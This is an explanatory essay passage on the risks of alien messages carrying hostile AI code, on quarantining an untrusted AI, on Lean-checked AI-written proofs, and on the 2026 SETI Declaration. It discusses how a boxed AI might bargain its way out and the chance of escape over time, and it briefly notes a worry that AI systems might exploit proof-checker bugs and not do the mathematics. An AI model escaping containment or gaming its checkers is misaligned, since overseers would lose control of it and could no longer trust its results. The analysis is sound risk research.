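The danger therefore shrinks quickly as the speed rises. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg calculated that fusion rockets could reach 80% of light speed and electromagnetic launchers 99%. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, list reasons why the actual speed might be lower. Probes need time to accelerate, brake and copy themselves, and thin gas between the stars may slow or damage them. But a slower expansion would be easier to see coming, and even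 at 90% of light speed, they write, we might notice it long before it arrived.

Barnett's other reason for doubt is that we should have seen something by now. In the model, a region settled by aliens and near enough to send us messages should look larger in the sky than the full Moon. If its inhabitants wanted our attention, a modest part of one large galaxy's energy would power a beacon visible across the observable universe. Since we see none, he concludes that they either aren't near us or haven't tried very hard to reach us.

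Barnett sees one way the theory could still hold, which is that an attacker might design a signal that only a civilization with good computers could detect. Had astronomers found a hostile program in the 1930s, when they first picked up radio waves from space, they would have had decades to study it before any machine could run it. Today it might be on the internet within days. Barnett admits that this sounds like an attempt to save the theory from the evidence. A deliberately faint signal would also remove the theory's main support, which was that we would find hostile messages first because they would be loud.

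Barnett put the chance that at least one of his objections holds, making the risk minimal, at about 99%. If they all fail, he gave a 10 to 20% chance that SETI will directly cause human extinction within the next thousand years. Multiplying the remaining 1% by 10 to 20% gives an overall risk of 0.1 to 0.2%. He called the estimate "highly non-robust", and lowering the 99% to 90% would make the risk ten times as high.

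Turchin's draft reached a higher figure for the 21st century alone:

| Condition | Turchin's guess |
|---|---|
| Other civilizations exist within radio range | 10% |
| A transmissible AI is possible | 90% |
| Some civilization able to attack exists in the part of the universe whose signals can reach us | 50% |
| We find its signal while still vulnerable | 50% |
| Somebody runs the program and loses control | 90% |
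| Everyone dies as a result | 80% |

The product is 1.62%, which he rounded to about 1%, give or take a factor of ten. The fourth guess looks much too high, because he expected us to be vulnerable for about 20 more years, and more than 60 years of searching have found no message. The 1% figure appears in the abstract of *The Risks Connected with Possibility of Finding Alien AI Code During SETI*, an early preprint, but not in the published paper, which says the risk "may be regarded as minor" and argues from the size of the possible loss.

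### Rules for a message nobody should run

Turchin wants SETI's rules to say more than that nobody should reply. He objects in particular to the requirement that astronomers publish a confirmed detection openly, and proposes these additions:

- The finders keep the exact source secret from everyone except a small group of trustees.
- They do not publish the full content, give it to other institutions or store it on a computer with an internet connection.
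- Nobody follows instructions in a message, runs a program from it or builds a machine that it describes.
- If a message proves dangerous, nobody may download it again, post it or own equipment that can receive it, and a satellite jams the signal.
- Searchers postpone deliberate SETI until humanity has its own superintelligent AI or understands AI better, or else they concentrate all of it in one centre.

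Keeping the source's location secret would matter most, because a private dish one to three metres across could receive the message if the signal were strong enough. It would also be the hardest rule to keep, because astronomers confirm a candidate by asking other observatories to look at the same place, which spreads the coordinates. The ban on receiving equipment would also be hard to enforce. Wright and colleagues note that nobody could tell an attempt to receive the signal from ordinary radio astronomy or satellite communication, and that stopping it would mean ending those industries.

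The rule against running the program is much simpler, because it applies to any message that contains instructions and anyone can tell whether they are about to break it. The ban on possession applies only if a message "is found" to be dangerous, and Turchin does not say who would make that finding. Two separate problems are how the trustees could study the content safely and whether an offline computer would isolate it enough. Barnett thought few people would accept a ban on SETI and proposed only that somebody review a confirmed message before its release.

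Alexander Panov, a Russian physicist who took part in these discussions, told Turchin that postponing SETI would not work. He thought a single, controlled international programme would be more likely to enforce strict rules. Turchin more or less agrees. SETI consists of many independent and enthusiastic groups, and even METI, which more people consider dangerous, has not stopped. A pause might also fail because Turchin expects signals from other galaxies to turn up in ordinary astronomy, which would continue while SETI waited. He is also unsure that an AI of our own would protect us, since an alien one might be millions of years ahead.

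### When running it might be worth the risk

Turchin's paper also contains an argument for breaking his own rule. Suppose 99% of civilizations at our stage die out, so we have a 1% chance of survival. If we then receive a message containing a program that is equally likely to save us or kill us, running it raises our chance from 1% to 50%.

The arithmetic is right for someone who cares only about survival, because the program is worth running whenever it is more likely to save us than we are to survive without it. But Turchin assumes the 50%, and his selection argument makes that figure hard to defend. At ten million to one, fewer than 1% of messages would be friendly if more than about one civilization in 100,000 were infected. Even if every friendly message saved its readers, the program would then have less than a 1% chance of saving us.

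In *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* (2025), James Miller and Turchin apply the same reasoning to AI made on Earth. They write that if we expect to lose control of our own AI, listening for an alien one becomes "a plausible Hail Mary", an idea they take from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. They argue that aliens who had kept control of their AI might rescue us, and that an alien AI that had escaped control would leave us no worse off, because our own AI would have doomed us anyway.

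They also consider the possibility that Earth could become the infected planet. They propose broadcasting a warning not to run or build anything sent from Earth until the recipients have somehow verified that a hostile AI isn't in control here. An AI that could no longer spread by radio would have to send ships. At 90% of light speed, these would reach the Andromeda galaxy about 280,000 years after the warning, which would give anyone there some time to prepare.

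The case for running an alien program is stronger when the people who receive it are desperate, and a hostile sender could exploit that. One of Turchin's four baits is a warning about an enemy. People who believed the warning would think they were less likely to survive, so the program would seem worth running even if they thought it was probably a trap.

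## Whether an untrusted message can be read safely

Turchin would let a small group of trustees study a message from space, but he doesn't explain how they could do it safely. Michael Hippke of Sonneberg Observatory in Germany and John Learned, a physicist at the University of Hawaii, argue in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (2018) that nobody could be sure of studying a complex message safely.

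### From paper to computer

They see little difficulty in reading a simple message safely. One of their examples is the SETI Decrypt Challenge, a practice puzzle of 1,902,341 ones and zeros. The prime factors of that number are 7, 359 and 757, which hints that the bits form rectangular pictures. Anyone who notices this can print the pictures and study them away from a computer. The message could then do harm only through its meaning, for instance by announcing that the senders will blow up the Sun tomorrow.

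A long message would need a computer to read it, because nobody can work through large diagrams and thousands of equations by hand. Displaying even a formula may mean running code, since mathematicians write formulas in TeX, a typesetting system that is also a full programming language. A sender who wants to save transmission time will compress the message and include instructions for decompressing it. The instructions could take billions of steps, so a computer would have to follow them, and it would then be running the sender's code.

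An art project showed how soon readers turn to computers. In May 2023, a European spacecraft at Mars broadcast a mock alien message called "A Sign in Space". According to ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024), 5,000 volunteers extracted it from the radio data in ten days. A father and daughter finally decoded it in June 2024, after running simulations for days. DePaulis explains in *A Sign in Space Message Decoded* that they treated the message as a cellular automaton, a grid that a computer updates repeatedly by a fixed rule. The result was a picture of five amino acids.

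Brian McConnell, a communication systems engineer, argues in *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!* (2021) that real senders would have practical reasons to include programs. He points out that listeners will probably miss the beginning of a message and will lose the signal whenever the Earth turns away from it. Asking even the nearest star for a repeat takes more than eight years. The sender should therefore split the message into pieces, add codes that let the receiver repair errors, and compress everything. Compression can shrink a photograph of the Earth from 27 megabytes to 0.4, with some loss of detail. But compressed data look like random numbers to anyone who doesn't know the method, so the sender has to supply the method too, most naturally as a program.

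McConnell's senders begin their language lesson with arithmetic rather than the pictures Turchin's use. They transmit lines such as "1 ? 1 = 2" and "1 ? 2 = 3" until the reader sees that the symbol means addition, and they teach the other symbols of a simple programming language in the same way. Programs can also respond to their readers immediately, so readers don't have to wait years for a reply. A simulation of the thousand main bodies in the sender's solar system would need less than 100 kilobytes. McConnell thinks a message could even contain an AI. He warns that we might be able to run such a program without understanding it, as we already do with our own AI systems, and says we should be careful where we let it run.

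A program can stop working if some of its symbols are corrupted, though. In the comments under McConnell's essay, a reader posted a joke message about a fleet armed with antimatter bombs, written in a programming language with only eight symbols. The blog's software garbled some of them. Another reader recognised the language and tried to repair the damage, but the resulting program produced gibberish and never stopped.

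Hippke and Learned next consider a message that contains an AI and introduces it as a friendly librarian. They imagine a secretive government group running it on a computer on the Moon, with bombs ready to destroy the machine. Carrigan's quarantine would keep the code away from other computers, but the group would still have to talk to the AI, or there would be no point in running it. The AI could offer valuable knowledge in exchange for concessions. Hippke and Learned expect that people would eventually agree to release it. They support this prediction with invented scenes and two citations, and report no experiment of their own.

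### Does a small chance always add up?

They then argue that if the AI has any chance at all of getting out in each period, it will eventually be free. This is true if the chance stays the same. If it is *p* each year, the chance that the AI is still contained after *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls towards zero as *n* grows. At 1% a year, the chance of release within a century is about 63%.

But the yearly chance of release might also fall over time. If it starts at 1% and halves every year, the yearly chances add up to 2%, and the total chance of release can't exceed that sum, however long the experiment lasts. Release becomes certain only if the sum of the yearly chances grows without limit. Even then it can take a very long time, for example if the chance is 1% in the first year, 1/2 of 1% in the second, 1/3 of 1% in the third, and so on.

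| Chance of release in each year | After 10 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.99% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 2.9% | 5.1% | 7.2% |
| 1%, halving every year | 1.98% | 1.99% | 1.99% |

Hippke and Learned give no reason to expect the yearly chance of escape to stay constant. It might fall as the researchers gain experience, or rise as the AI learns more about them. The researchers could also use the bombs to end the experiment. If they did so after five years, the total risk at 1% a year would be 4.9%.

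Stopping helps less if many people have the message. If a hundred laboratories each run the program for one year, each with an independent 1% chance of releasing it, the chance that at least one does is 63%, the same as for one laboratory running it for a century. The Moon experiment assumes that only one group has a copy. McConnell expects anyone with an internet connection to join in the decoding, and Hippke and Learned themselves write that nobody could contain a message that amateurs can receive repeatedly.

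### Destroy it or read it?

The paper's abstract advises risk-averse readers to destroy complex messages. But its last sentence says that the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large, so "we strongly encourage to read an incoming message". One reader of Schneier on Security's *Malware from Space* (2018) complained that the paper never explains this weighing of risk against benefit. Schneier himself commented that we are "more likely to be enslaved by malicious AIs".

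The two pieces of advice are consistent because they are for people with different attitudes to risk. Suppose reading the message does harm with probability *p* and otherwise brings a benefit. Someone who goes by the average outcome should read it if *p* times the harm is less than (1 − *p*) times the benefit. If the harm is a thousand times as large as the benefit, *p* must be below about 0.1%. Someone who considers extinction infinitely bad can't accept any *p* above zero and has to destroy the message. Hippke and Learned take the first view, though they don't put numbers on either side of this comparison.

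The second view is hard to put into practice because almost nothing is free of risk. *Estimating the prevalence of malicious extraterrestrial civilizations* (2022) makes this point about sending messages and suggests comparing the risk with that of global natural catastrophes.

Astronomers could destroy a message only if a single site received it only once, and they could hardly confirm such a signal. In *Beyond the Beacon*, Garrett (2026) expects that the raw data, or the means of getting them, will usually be widely available before anyone knows they contain something to decode. He prefers "prudent stewardship" to leaving a message unread. His more immediate worries are that people will act on a wrong decoding or run instructions they don't understand.

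Computer science gives the paper's title some support. Clive Robinson, another commenter on Schneier's blog, pointed to Alan Turing's work on the limits of computation, which implies that no program can correctly determine whether any given program is malicious in every case. But this rules out only a test that works for all programs. People can still prove things about particular programs, and some kinds of content are much easier to check than others.

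### A proof from an untrusted source

To show how hard code is to read, Hippke and Learned used a formula that they said came from "the proof of the Riemann hypothesis". No such proof existed in 2018. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of those zeros govern how regularly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with its AI, Claude.

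It came as 17 million lines in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Alpöge published no conventional paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, as Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports. So mathematicians had received something very like the message that worried Hippke and Learned: an AI had helped to write it, and it was far too long to study on paper. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's library of established mathematics.)

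They could do this without trusting Alpöge or Claude. Each step of a Lean proof must follow from the axioms or earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules. A small program, the kernel, checks every step against those rules and rejects the proof if one fails. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why they took a step. In the same way, anyone can multiply 7, 359 and 757 to check whether they make 1,902,341, even if an enemy supplied the factors.

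Lean files can also contain ordinary programs that help to construct the proof, and these can do anything to the computer that runs them. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore groups unreviewed AI-written proofs with malicious ones. It recommends building them in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, and exporting the finished proof as a file. Checkers outside the sandbox then read this file as data and never run it. The Lean and Mathlib communities followed this procedure.

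*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the compressed size of the exported proof as 7.7 gigabytes. At the 10 kilobytes a second that Carrigan assumed, it would take about nine days to receive. One checker processed it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds. The sandbox is a kind of quarantine, but an easier one to maintain than the computer on the Moon, because nobody has to talk to the proof or grant it anything.

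Mathematicians still have to trust the proof checkers. In *Riemann con leche*, the Lean developer Joachim Breitner (2026) writes that AI systems became very good at finding bugs in these checkers during 2026, and that some people worried an AI might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics. He hasn't seen an AI agent try this unless somebody asked it to. In response to the worry, he supervised Claude in writing a new checker, con-leche, and a proof that it never accepts a false theorem.

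Claude thus helped to write both the Riemann proof and one of the programs that checked it. This would be a serious weakness if con-leche had been the only checker. But Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's own proof (de Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*), and other people wrote several of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof, so a false proof would have had to pass all of them.

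People must also check that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they wanted, because Lean can't check this. The Riemann hypothesis takes two lines to state in Mathlib, and experts had examined those lines carefully. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example of a bad statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but allows the numbers to be zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ makes it false. Lean would never accept a proof of that, but it would accept a proof of something true that is less important than the reader thinks. Buzzard looked at 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code and found about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

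None of this requires anyone to understand the proof. Mathematicians know that the theorem is true, but may need years to learn why. A 265-page draft guide to the proof, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), still depends on thirteen statements it doesn't prove.

### What a proof checker cannot check

Hippke and Learned wrote that we can only destroy a complex message or take the risk. There is now a third option for theorems and proofs, which people could translate into the proof assistant Lean and check with its kernel. The translation might be very hard, but if people wrote the theorem statements themselves, a mistake in translating a proof could not make a false theorem pass. A correct theorem could still do harm, for example by showing how to break a widely used cipher.

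The method also works for some programs. In a talk in May 2026, de Moura described how an AI rewrote zlib, a library for compressing data, in Lean, and then proved that compressing and decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns exactly the original. Hippke and Learned used decompression as an example of dangerous code. But the programmers knew what zlib was for, so they could say exactly what it had to do. Nobody on Earth would have the original of an alien file to compare with the result. People might still prove that an alien program always stops and changes nothing except its own output. That would remove much of the technical danger, but they would not know whether the output was true.

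Designs and advice are even harder to verify. "This drug cures cancer and harms nobody" is a claim about human bodies, which no set of axioms describes completely. A proof about a simplified model of the body would be only as reliable as the model, so someone would still have to make the drug and test it. An AI in the message would be the hardest to verify, because nobody knows how to write "this program will treat people well" as a precise statement, let alone prove it. Almost everything that Turchin's senders might use as bait is a design or advice.

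People can choose what to ask an AI on Earth, which is one advantage it has over a distant sender as an untrusted source. Alpöge, for example, could give Claude a problem that mathematicians had stated precisely long before. The recipients of an alien message would get only what the sender chose to transmit.

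## The SETI declarations of 1989, 2010 and 2026

Astronomers who received such a message would have one document to guide them, the International Academy of Astronautics' Declaration of Principles. The current version, dated 1 June 2026, sets out eight principles in four pages and replaces versions from 1989 and 2010. The Declaration is SETI's main post-detection protocol, a set of rules that researchers agree on in advance for verifying a detection, announcing it and deciding about a reply.

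According to Supercluster, Allan Goodman of Georgetown University proposed a four-step code of conduct in 1985, four years before the first declaration. It included public reporting, international consultation and diplomatic immunity for any aliens who visited. The declaration's drafters were more worried about false claims. The Christian Science Monitor's *Averting 'E.T.' Fraud*, published in May 1989, pointed to radar emissions that mimic an alien signal and to "self-serving claimants" who could exploit the attention. A position paper on the website of Leonardo, an arts and science organisation, records that six international space and astronomy bodies endorsed the 1989 declaration. Leonardo's *Declaration of Principles Concerning Activities Following the Detection of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* gives its full text, and the SETI Institute's *Protocols for an ETI Signal Detection* gives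 the full 2010 text.

### Checking a candidate

Under the 1989 Declaration, the discoverer had to establish that extraterrestrial intelligence was the most plausible explanation for a signal, while other parties to the Declaration tried to confirm the signal from other sites. The 2010 version called for observations at more than one facility "and/or" by more than one organisation, so an institute with two telescopes could confirm its own discovery. The 2026 version closes that gap by calling for several facilities and more than one organisation, with different instruments and methods. The last condition matters because two observatories that share a receiver design or software can share its faults. Observations with a different receiver might have shown whether the lopsided polarization of the K2-155 signal came from the instrument.

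The 2026 declaration sets a higher standard for verification than the 2010 one, but in weaker language. In the 2010 text the discoverer "will make all efforts" to verify a detection, while in the 2026 text the discoverer "should endeavour to make all efforts", which "should ideally include" independent observations.

The 2010 and 2026 declarations both require the other investigators involved to agree, and both let the discoverers judge whether the result is certain enough to be credible. Neither sets a numerical threshold or provides for an outside panel, so part of the verification falls to the people with the most to gain from a positive result.

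### Silence, rumours and corrections

Under the 1989 declaration, the parties were supposed to tell one another about the evidence first and say nothing in public until they knew whether it was credible. Since 2010, researchers have not had to disclose checks that are still under way. The 2010 version also included a request for "no premature disclosures". The 2026 version drops that request and acknowledges that researchers may have to talk about a candidate to dispel rumours.

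The astronomers Duncan Forgan and Alexander Scholz wanted much more openness. MIT Technology Review's *Too Bad We Didn't Find Aliens Before the Internet Was Invented* (2016) quotes their proposal that a team submit a tentative detection for peer review and publish the signal and all its data at the same time. Outsiders could then find a mistake within days. They would also have the complete data before anyone knew whether the signal was real or what it contained.

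One duty in the 2026 version is entirely new. Researchers who have reported a candidate and later find that it is not extraterrestrial should say so promptly and clearly. The 1989 version only allowed the finder of an unconfirmed signal to publish it like any other unknown phenomenon. But the new duty applies only once analysis has ruled out an extraterrestrial origin, which never happens for some of the most interesting candidates. The Wow! signal, for example, has gone unexplained for almost 50 years. Under Forgan and Scholz's rule for such cases, a team that cannot confirm a detection must publish a statement saying so.

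The 2026 version also separates the duties of researchers from those of their employers. A scientist may refuse to deal with the media, including social media, but should try to ensure that the institution keeps the public informed. The institution should protect its researchers' safety and careers. The 2026 version also drops the Rio Scale, which the 2010 version recommended for telling the public how significant a candidate detection was. According to *What Happens After First Contact?* (Blue Marble Space and Lau, 2026), the new version replaced it with a commitment to up-to-date practices in science and risk communication.

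### Announcing and storing a discovery

Once investigators confirm a detection, they or their institutions should promptly report it to the public, other scientists and the Secretary-General of the United Nations. This guidance has changed little since 1989. The list of other recipients shrank to the International Astronomical Union in 2010, and the drafters added several UN bodies in 2026. The full verification report should also go through peer review, which often takes months. The drafters did not settle whether the announcement may come before the review ends.

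More importantly, the 1989 discoverer was also supposed to inform the relevant national authorities before any public announcement, and both later versions omit that step. Under the later rules, a government gets no early warning and has less opportunity to keep the discovery to itself. It could still order silence if its laws allowed, because the 2026 version tells researchers to comply with relevant laws.

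All three versions ask discoverers to preserve their data and to seek protection for the signal's frequency through the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates use of the radio spectrum. The 2026 version also asks them to preserve their analysis code and methods, keep tamper-proof records and use at least two archives in different places. These measures would preserve the evidence if a fire or an official destroyed the copy at one site, and would let later researchers show that nobody had altered it.

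### The advisory subcommittee

Under the 1989 declaration, an international committee of experts was to be formed only after credible evidence was found. Until then, the Academy's SETI committee was to keep a list of volunteers. By 2010 a Post-Detection Task Group existed. Under the 2026 version, the SETI committee "will maintain" a subcommittee of people from science, ethics, law, the social sciences and communication to advise after a confirmed detection.

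The subcommittee probably did not exist when the International Academy of Astronautics adopted the text, although the word "maintain" suggests that it did. Four days later, the Academy announced in a press release that the SETI committee would "now move to establish" it. Garrett and colleagues, who drafted the Declaration, had written the previous year of reconstituting such a group, so the one from 2010 had evidently lapsed. In October 2026 Garrett still said the Declaration proposed establishing the body. Unlike most of the other promises, this one does not depend on finding aliens, so a delay is some evidence of how much work the committee's volunteers can take on.

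### No reply before consultation

The best-known principle is the consultation norm, which bars anyone from replying to a signal or otherwise acting for humanity before broad international consultation. The drafters have changed its terms in each revision.

| Version | Who should hold back | What must come first | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Everyone | Consultations "have taken place" | Not specified, except that the consultations are international |
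| 2010 | Signatories | "Seeking guidance and consent" | A broadly representative international body, such as the UN |
| 2026 | Everyone | The outcome of consultations | The UN and other broadly representative international bodies |

On a literal reading, none of these versions obliges anyone to accept a refusal. The 1989 version requires only that consultations take place, the 2010 version requires only that signatories seek consent, and the 2026 version bans replies only until there is an outcome. The drafters surely meant a refusal to count, but they did not say so. Garrett writes in *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI* that he expects his own committee would advise against replying.

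The larger gap is the lack of an agreed procedure for consultation. The 1989 version left this to "a separate agreement, declaration or arrangement", and the 2026 version does the same in nearly the same words. The committee drafted a companion declaration on sending messages in 1995 and presented both documents to the UN's space committee in 2000, but the companion never got beyond a draft. If a signal arrived tomorrow, researchers would know to wait for the UN, but the UN would have no agreed way of reaching a decision. The rule also covers only replies, not unprompted messages (METI).

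Under the eighth and last principle, researchers should work with ethicists and legal authorities on standards for handling evidence. These standards also have yet to be written.

### How the 2026 version was made

Garrett and colleagues describe most of the drafting. In 2022, the SETI committee appointed a task group of Garrett, the anthropologist Kathryn Denning, the space lawyer Leslie Tennen and the science-communication researcher Carol Oliver. The group reported on its work at the annual astronautical congresses, in Baku in 2023 and in Milan in 2024, where it presented a first draft.

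In spring 2025 the group gave committee members three weeks to rate each principle from 1 to 10 and add comments. About 15% replied. The group sorted the replies with ChatGPT's help and produced a new draft on 1 August. It then invited comments from a wider circle that included early-career researchers, a post-detection research group at the University of St Andrews and about 25 experts in space law. The group estimated that it had invited over 350 people, after allowing for those on more than one mailing list. It received 30 responses to the main form.

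The Academy's press release states that the process "involved more than 350 SETI researchers and practitioners", which matches the number of people invited. Fewer than one in ten of them filled in the form, though others may have contributed by email or at the congresses. Of the 27 who rated the whole draft, at least 19 (over 70%) gave it 8 or more out of 10. This is good evidence that few of the people who cared enough to answer disliked the draft, but we can infer little from it about the other 320.

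The reply clause caused the most trouble. The October 2024 draft was stricter than the 2010 version, and in August 2025 the group proposed a milder alternative. In the draft of 25 September, the group settled on the present compromise, dropping the word "consent" but asking everyone to wait. Garrett and colleagues wrote at the time that the wording was still under discussion, but the clause did not change in the final version.

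Members also disagreed about whether to include unidentified objects in the atmosphere. Most wanted to leave them out because they did not think the claims about them were scientifically rigorous, but a minority, including the Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb, wanted them in. Garrett decided that the rules would apply only above an altitude of 100 kilometres, the usual boundary of space, so they would cover an alien probe drifting through the solar system but not a strange light over an airfield.

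The committee voted in December 2025 and January 2026. *A new version of the SETI protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2026) reports "a very high approval rate among voters" but gives neither the count nor the turnout. The Academy's trustees then adopted the text. The September draft named only the SETI committee as its author, but the final version is written on behalf of the whole Academy.

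The formal presentation was due at the next congress, which opened in Antalya, Türkiye, on 5 October, according to Xinhua's *77th Int'l Astronautical Congress opens in Türkiye's Antalya* (2026). *A New Version of the SETI Protocols*, the programme entry by Denning, Garrett and colleagues (2026), lists a named lecture by Denning on the Declaration for the following afternoon. Garrett reports that researchers at the congress also presented two sets of draft guidelines to supplement the Declaration, one on communicating searches and detections to the public and one on the safety of scientists. Neither set covers what to do with the contents of a signal.

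### Whom it binds

The 2026 Declaration has no signatories. The 1989 version had "parties", and the Academy was supposed to circulate a list of them every year, while the 2010 version had "signatories" and a list on file. For the 2026 version, the task group considered asking organisations to sign but decided against it because it saw the protocols as the collective responsibility of the SETI community.

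The SETI League, to which Leech belonged, took the opposite approach. Its *Detection Protocols*, endorsed by its trustees in December 1997, begin "I, the undersigned", and each participant first promises to run the receiving station according to sound engineering practice. A signature makes clear who made the promise, but anyone who has not signed can claim to be exempt, as the 2010 reply clause allowed. A rule for everybody avoids that loophole, but then no particular person has promised anything. The 2026 Declaration has a trigger, a verifier and a set of actions, but it lacks the fourth part of a precommitted response, a specific person who is bound by it.

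The Declaration also lacks penalties. A researcher who broke its rules might lose the respect of colleagues, or perhaps a grant, but the Academy has given itself no power to investigate or punish. The Declaration offers guidance only to those "participating in" SETI, although Garrett expects the discoverer to be somebody looking for something else. The 1989 version referred more broadly to "any individual, public or private research institution, or governmental agency" that believed it had found something.

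No version of the declaration binds a government. The 1989 version came closest, by basing the report to the UN on Article XI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which requires states to inform the Secretary-General about their activities in space "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable". The treaty binds the states that joined it, but a government could argue that listening from the ground is not an activity in space, or that disclosure was not practicable. The 2026 version does not mention the treaty.

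### Contents that might do harm

The 2010 declaration added a requirement that the discoverer's report include "any detected information content of the signal itself". The 2026 version shortens this to "any detected information content" and adds that all data bearing on the evidence should go to the international scientific community. It contains no exception for content that might be dangerous and no rule against running a program found in a signal. Turchin's proposals to keep the source secret and withhold the full content would therefore contradict it.

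Two phrases in the 2026 version come close to addressing hazardous messages. Principle 4 calls for "safe, reliable, and resilient handling of data", and Principle 5 says that researchers should protect the evidence with "tamper-proof records, and precautionary protocols". In context, both principles are about guarding the data against loss and forgery, rather than against any harm it might do to people. Read on its own, "precautionary protocols" could include Carrigan's quarantine. Nobody has defined the phrase, so the committee could still give it a wider meaning in a later guideline.

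One reason for the silence is that most radio searches still look for a bare tone, which contains nothing to withhold. Another is that a secrecy rule would weaken the independent checks that everything else depends on, and would probably fail anyway. These reasons count against Turchin's secrecy, but the drafters could still have added one sentence saying that nobody should run instructions from a signal on a computer connected to a network. Researchers could follow that rule and still publish every bit of a message.

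In *Beyond the Beacon*, Garrett nearly concedes that the Declaration needs a supplement here, calling the handling of information content one of the most pressing subjects for further guidance. He argues that confirming a signal and deciding what to do with its contents amount to a single decision for a simple beacon, but may have to be separate decisions for a message that contains usable information. The second decision is harder because nobody can recall data once many people have copies.

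The timing makes this harder, because astronomers might first notice only that a signal is modulated, later recover a string of symbols, and understand them years afterwards, if ever. A signal they had announced as a harmless tone could also have a fainter, wider component that carries a message. By the time they found out, they would already have published the data, following the Declaration.

Garrett asks what standards a claimed decoding should meet, especially one made with AI, but proposes no rule. Software can already recognise modulation in unfamiliar signals, but a system trained only on human languages and images might produce a fluent translation that reflects its training more than the signal. He suggests learning from the oversight of dual-use research, which can serve both peaceful and harmful ends and whose reviewers weigh risks against benefits before the work begins. That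 experience would help in deciding whether to run or build something described in a message. It is less helpful for decisions about publication, because reviewers can stop a laboratory experiment but not a transmitter in another solar system.

### Would a state try to keep the signal?

The Declaration's openness rests on the assumption that astronomers will control the news of a discovery. Kenneth Wisian and John Traphagan challenged that assumption in *The Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2020) by looking at how states behave when they expect a strategic advantage. Wisian is a geophysicist and a retired US Air Force major general, and Traphagan is an anthropologist.

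Wisian (2020) set out the reasoning for a general audience in *On SETI, International Law, and Realpolitik*. Communicating between the stars takes large installations and specialised staff, and he supposed that the world has a dozen such sites. The United States and its allies chose to attack far more infrastructure targets than that in Iraq. A superpower might therefore conclude that it could keep its own access to the aliens and destroy everyone else's, which could lead to the first war fought purely over information. Wisian argued that in such a crisis, a protocol written by scientists is "unlikely to be of any concern at all" to governments.

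Wright and colleagues replied that this could happen only in very narrow circumstances. The signal would have to come from one of the nearest stars and contain a great deal of intelligible information. It would have to be strong enough to carry that information but so weak that only the largest telescopes could receive it. A few exchanges would have to reveal new physics that was powerful enough to let a country dominate the world and simple enough for us to use soon. Most of the stars that SETI searches are at least 200 light-years away, so an answer to our first question would take at least 400 years, and other countries could build telescopes in the meantime.

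Wright and colleagues oppose armed guards for the same reason they oppose secrecy, since guards at an observatory would make foreign governments suspect a discovery even if there had been none. Secrets also leak, as when other countries obtained the design of nuclear weapons through espionage within a few years. They would rather have observatories release raw data routinely, as soon as they can. An unexplained gap would then be a sign to other astronomers that somebody might be hiding something.

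Wisian answered in an interview with Cooper and Donlin (2022), published in *Would Global Conflict Follow First Contact?*, that "it's perception that matters". A government could start a war over a signal that contained nothing useful if it believed the signal was useful. Wright and colleagues accept this, and it is the strongest part of the case. But it also weakens the argument for guards and fences, which would encourage that belief. Wisian thought the critics had exaggerated what he was asking for and compared it to the ordinary precautions at any government building, although the paper's models for security included biological weapons laboratories and nuclear plants.

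Jason Wright, the astronomer among the critics, told Cooper and Donlin that a state could seize an observatory but "can't guard the coordinates and frequency with guns". By then the discoverers would have sent both to other observatories to get the signal confirmed. This argument is convincing if the discoverers are astronomers who follow the Declaration. But Michael Michaud, a former American diplomat who helped draft the 1989 version, told the same reporters that Russia or China might say nothing until it had extracted whatever was most useful. A Western intelligence agency that picked up a signal by chance might also keep quiet, to avoid revealing what its equipment can do. Such an agency never publishes its raw data, so nobody would notice that anything was missing.

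Wright conceded that a monopoly might be possible if the message were a one-way encyclopaedia, since its readers would not need a conversation. Garrett, who has since built on this point, agrees that openness should remain the default and that secrecy is the greater risk. But even if a channel is hard to monopolise, there is still an incentive to be first to decode and use what comes through it. A race like the one Turchin describes could therefore start even if everybody had the signal.

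He adds large companies to the list of competitors. Some already have the computing power and AI, and in some cases the ground stations, to record and study a signal on their own, and they would have no duty to share what they learned. He writes that openness is a norm that "binds only those who choose to observe it". He hopes, more modestly, that people will judge all other claims against the public scientific record. That could expose a company that lied about a message, but not one that read the message and kept quiet.

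Despite their disagreement, both camps want rules that would make it hard for any country to withhold data. Wisian proposed binding treaties, which he called "admittedly a long-shot", and observatories under joint international command whose data would reach every partner without interruption. Wright and colleagues want states to commit to open access, perhaps by law, and cite the Antarctic Treaty, which lets each country inspect the others' stations. Either plan would need governments to take an interest before a detection. Cooper and Donlin report that Jill Tarter of the SETI Institute had worked for years to get politicians interested in SETI and that the UN had shown no interest in making the protocol law.

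## False alarms, hoaxes and leaks, 1967 to 2021

No government backs the Declaration, so it works only if researchers follow it when they think they have found something. Four episodes show how they have behaved. The first came 22 years before any rules existed, and the other three came while the 1989 or 2010 version was current.

| Episode | Who knew at first | Time taken to explain it | When outsiders heard | What it was |
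|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge, 1967 | Part of one observatory | Five or six weeks to drop the alien explanation | February 1968, with the explanation | Pulsars |
| Green Bank, 1997 | A SETI Institute team | Less than a day | Within hours, before the explanation | A spacecraft |
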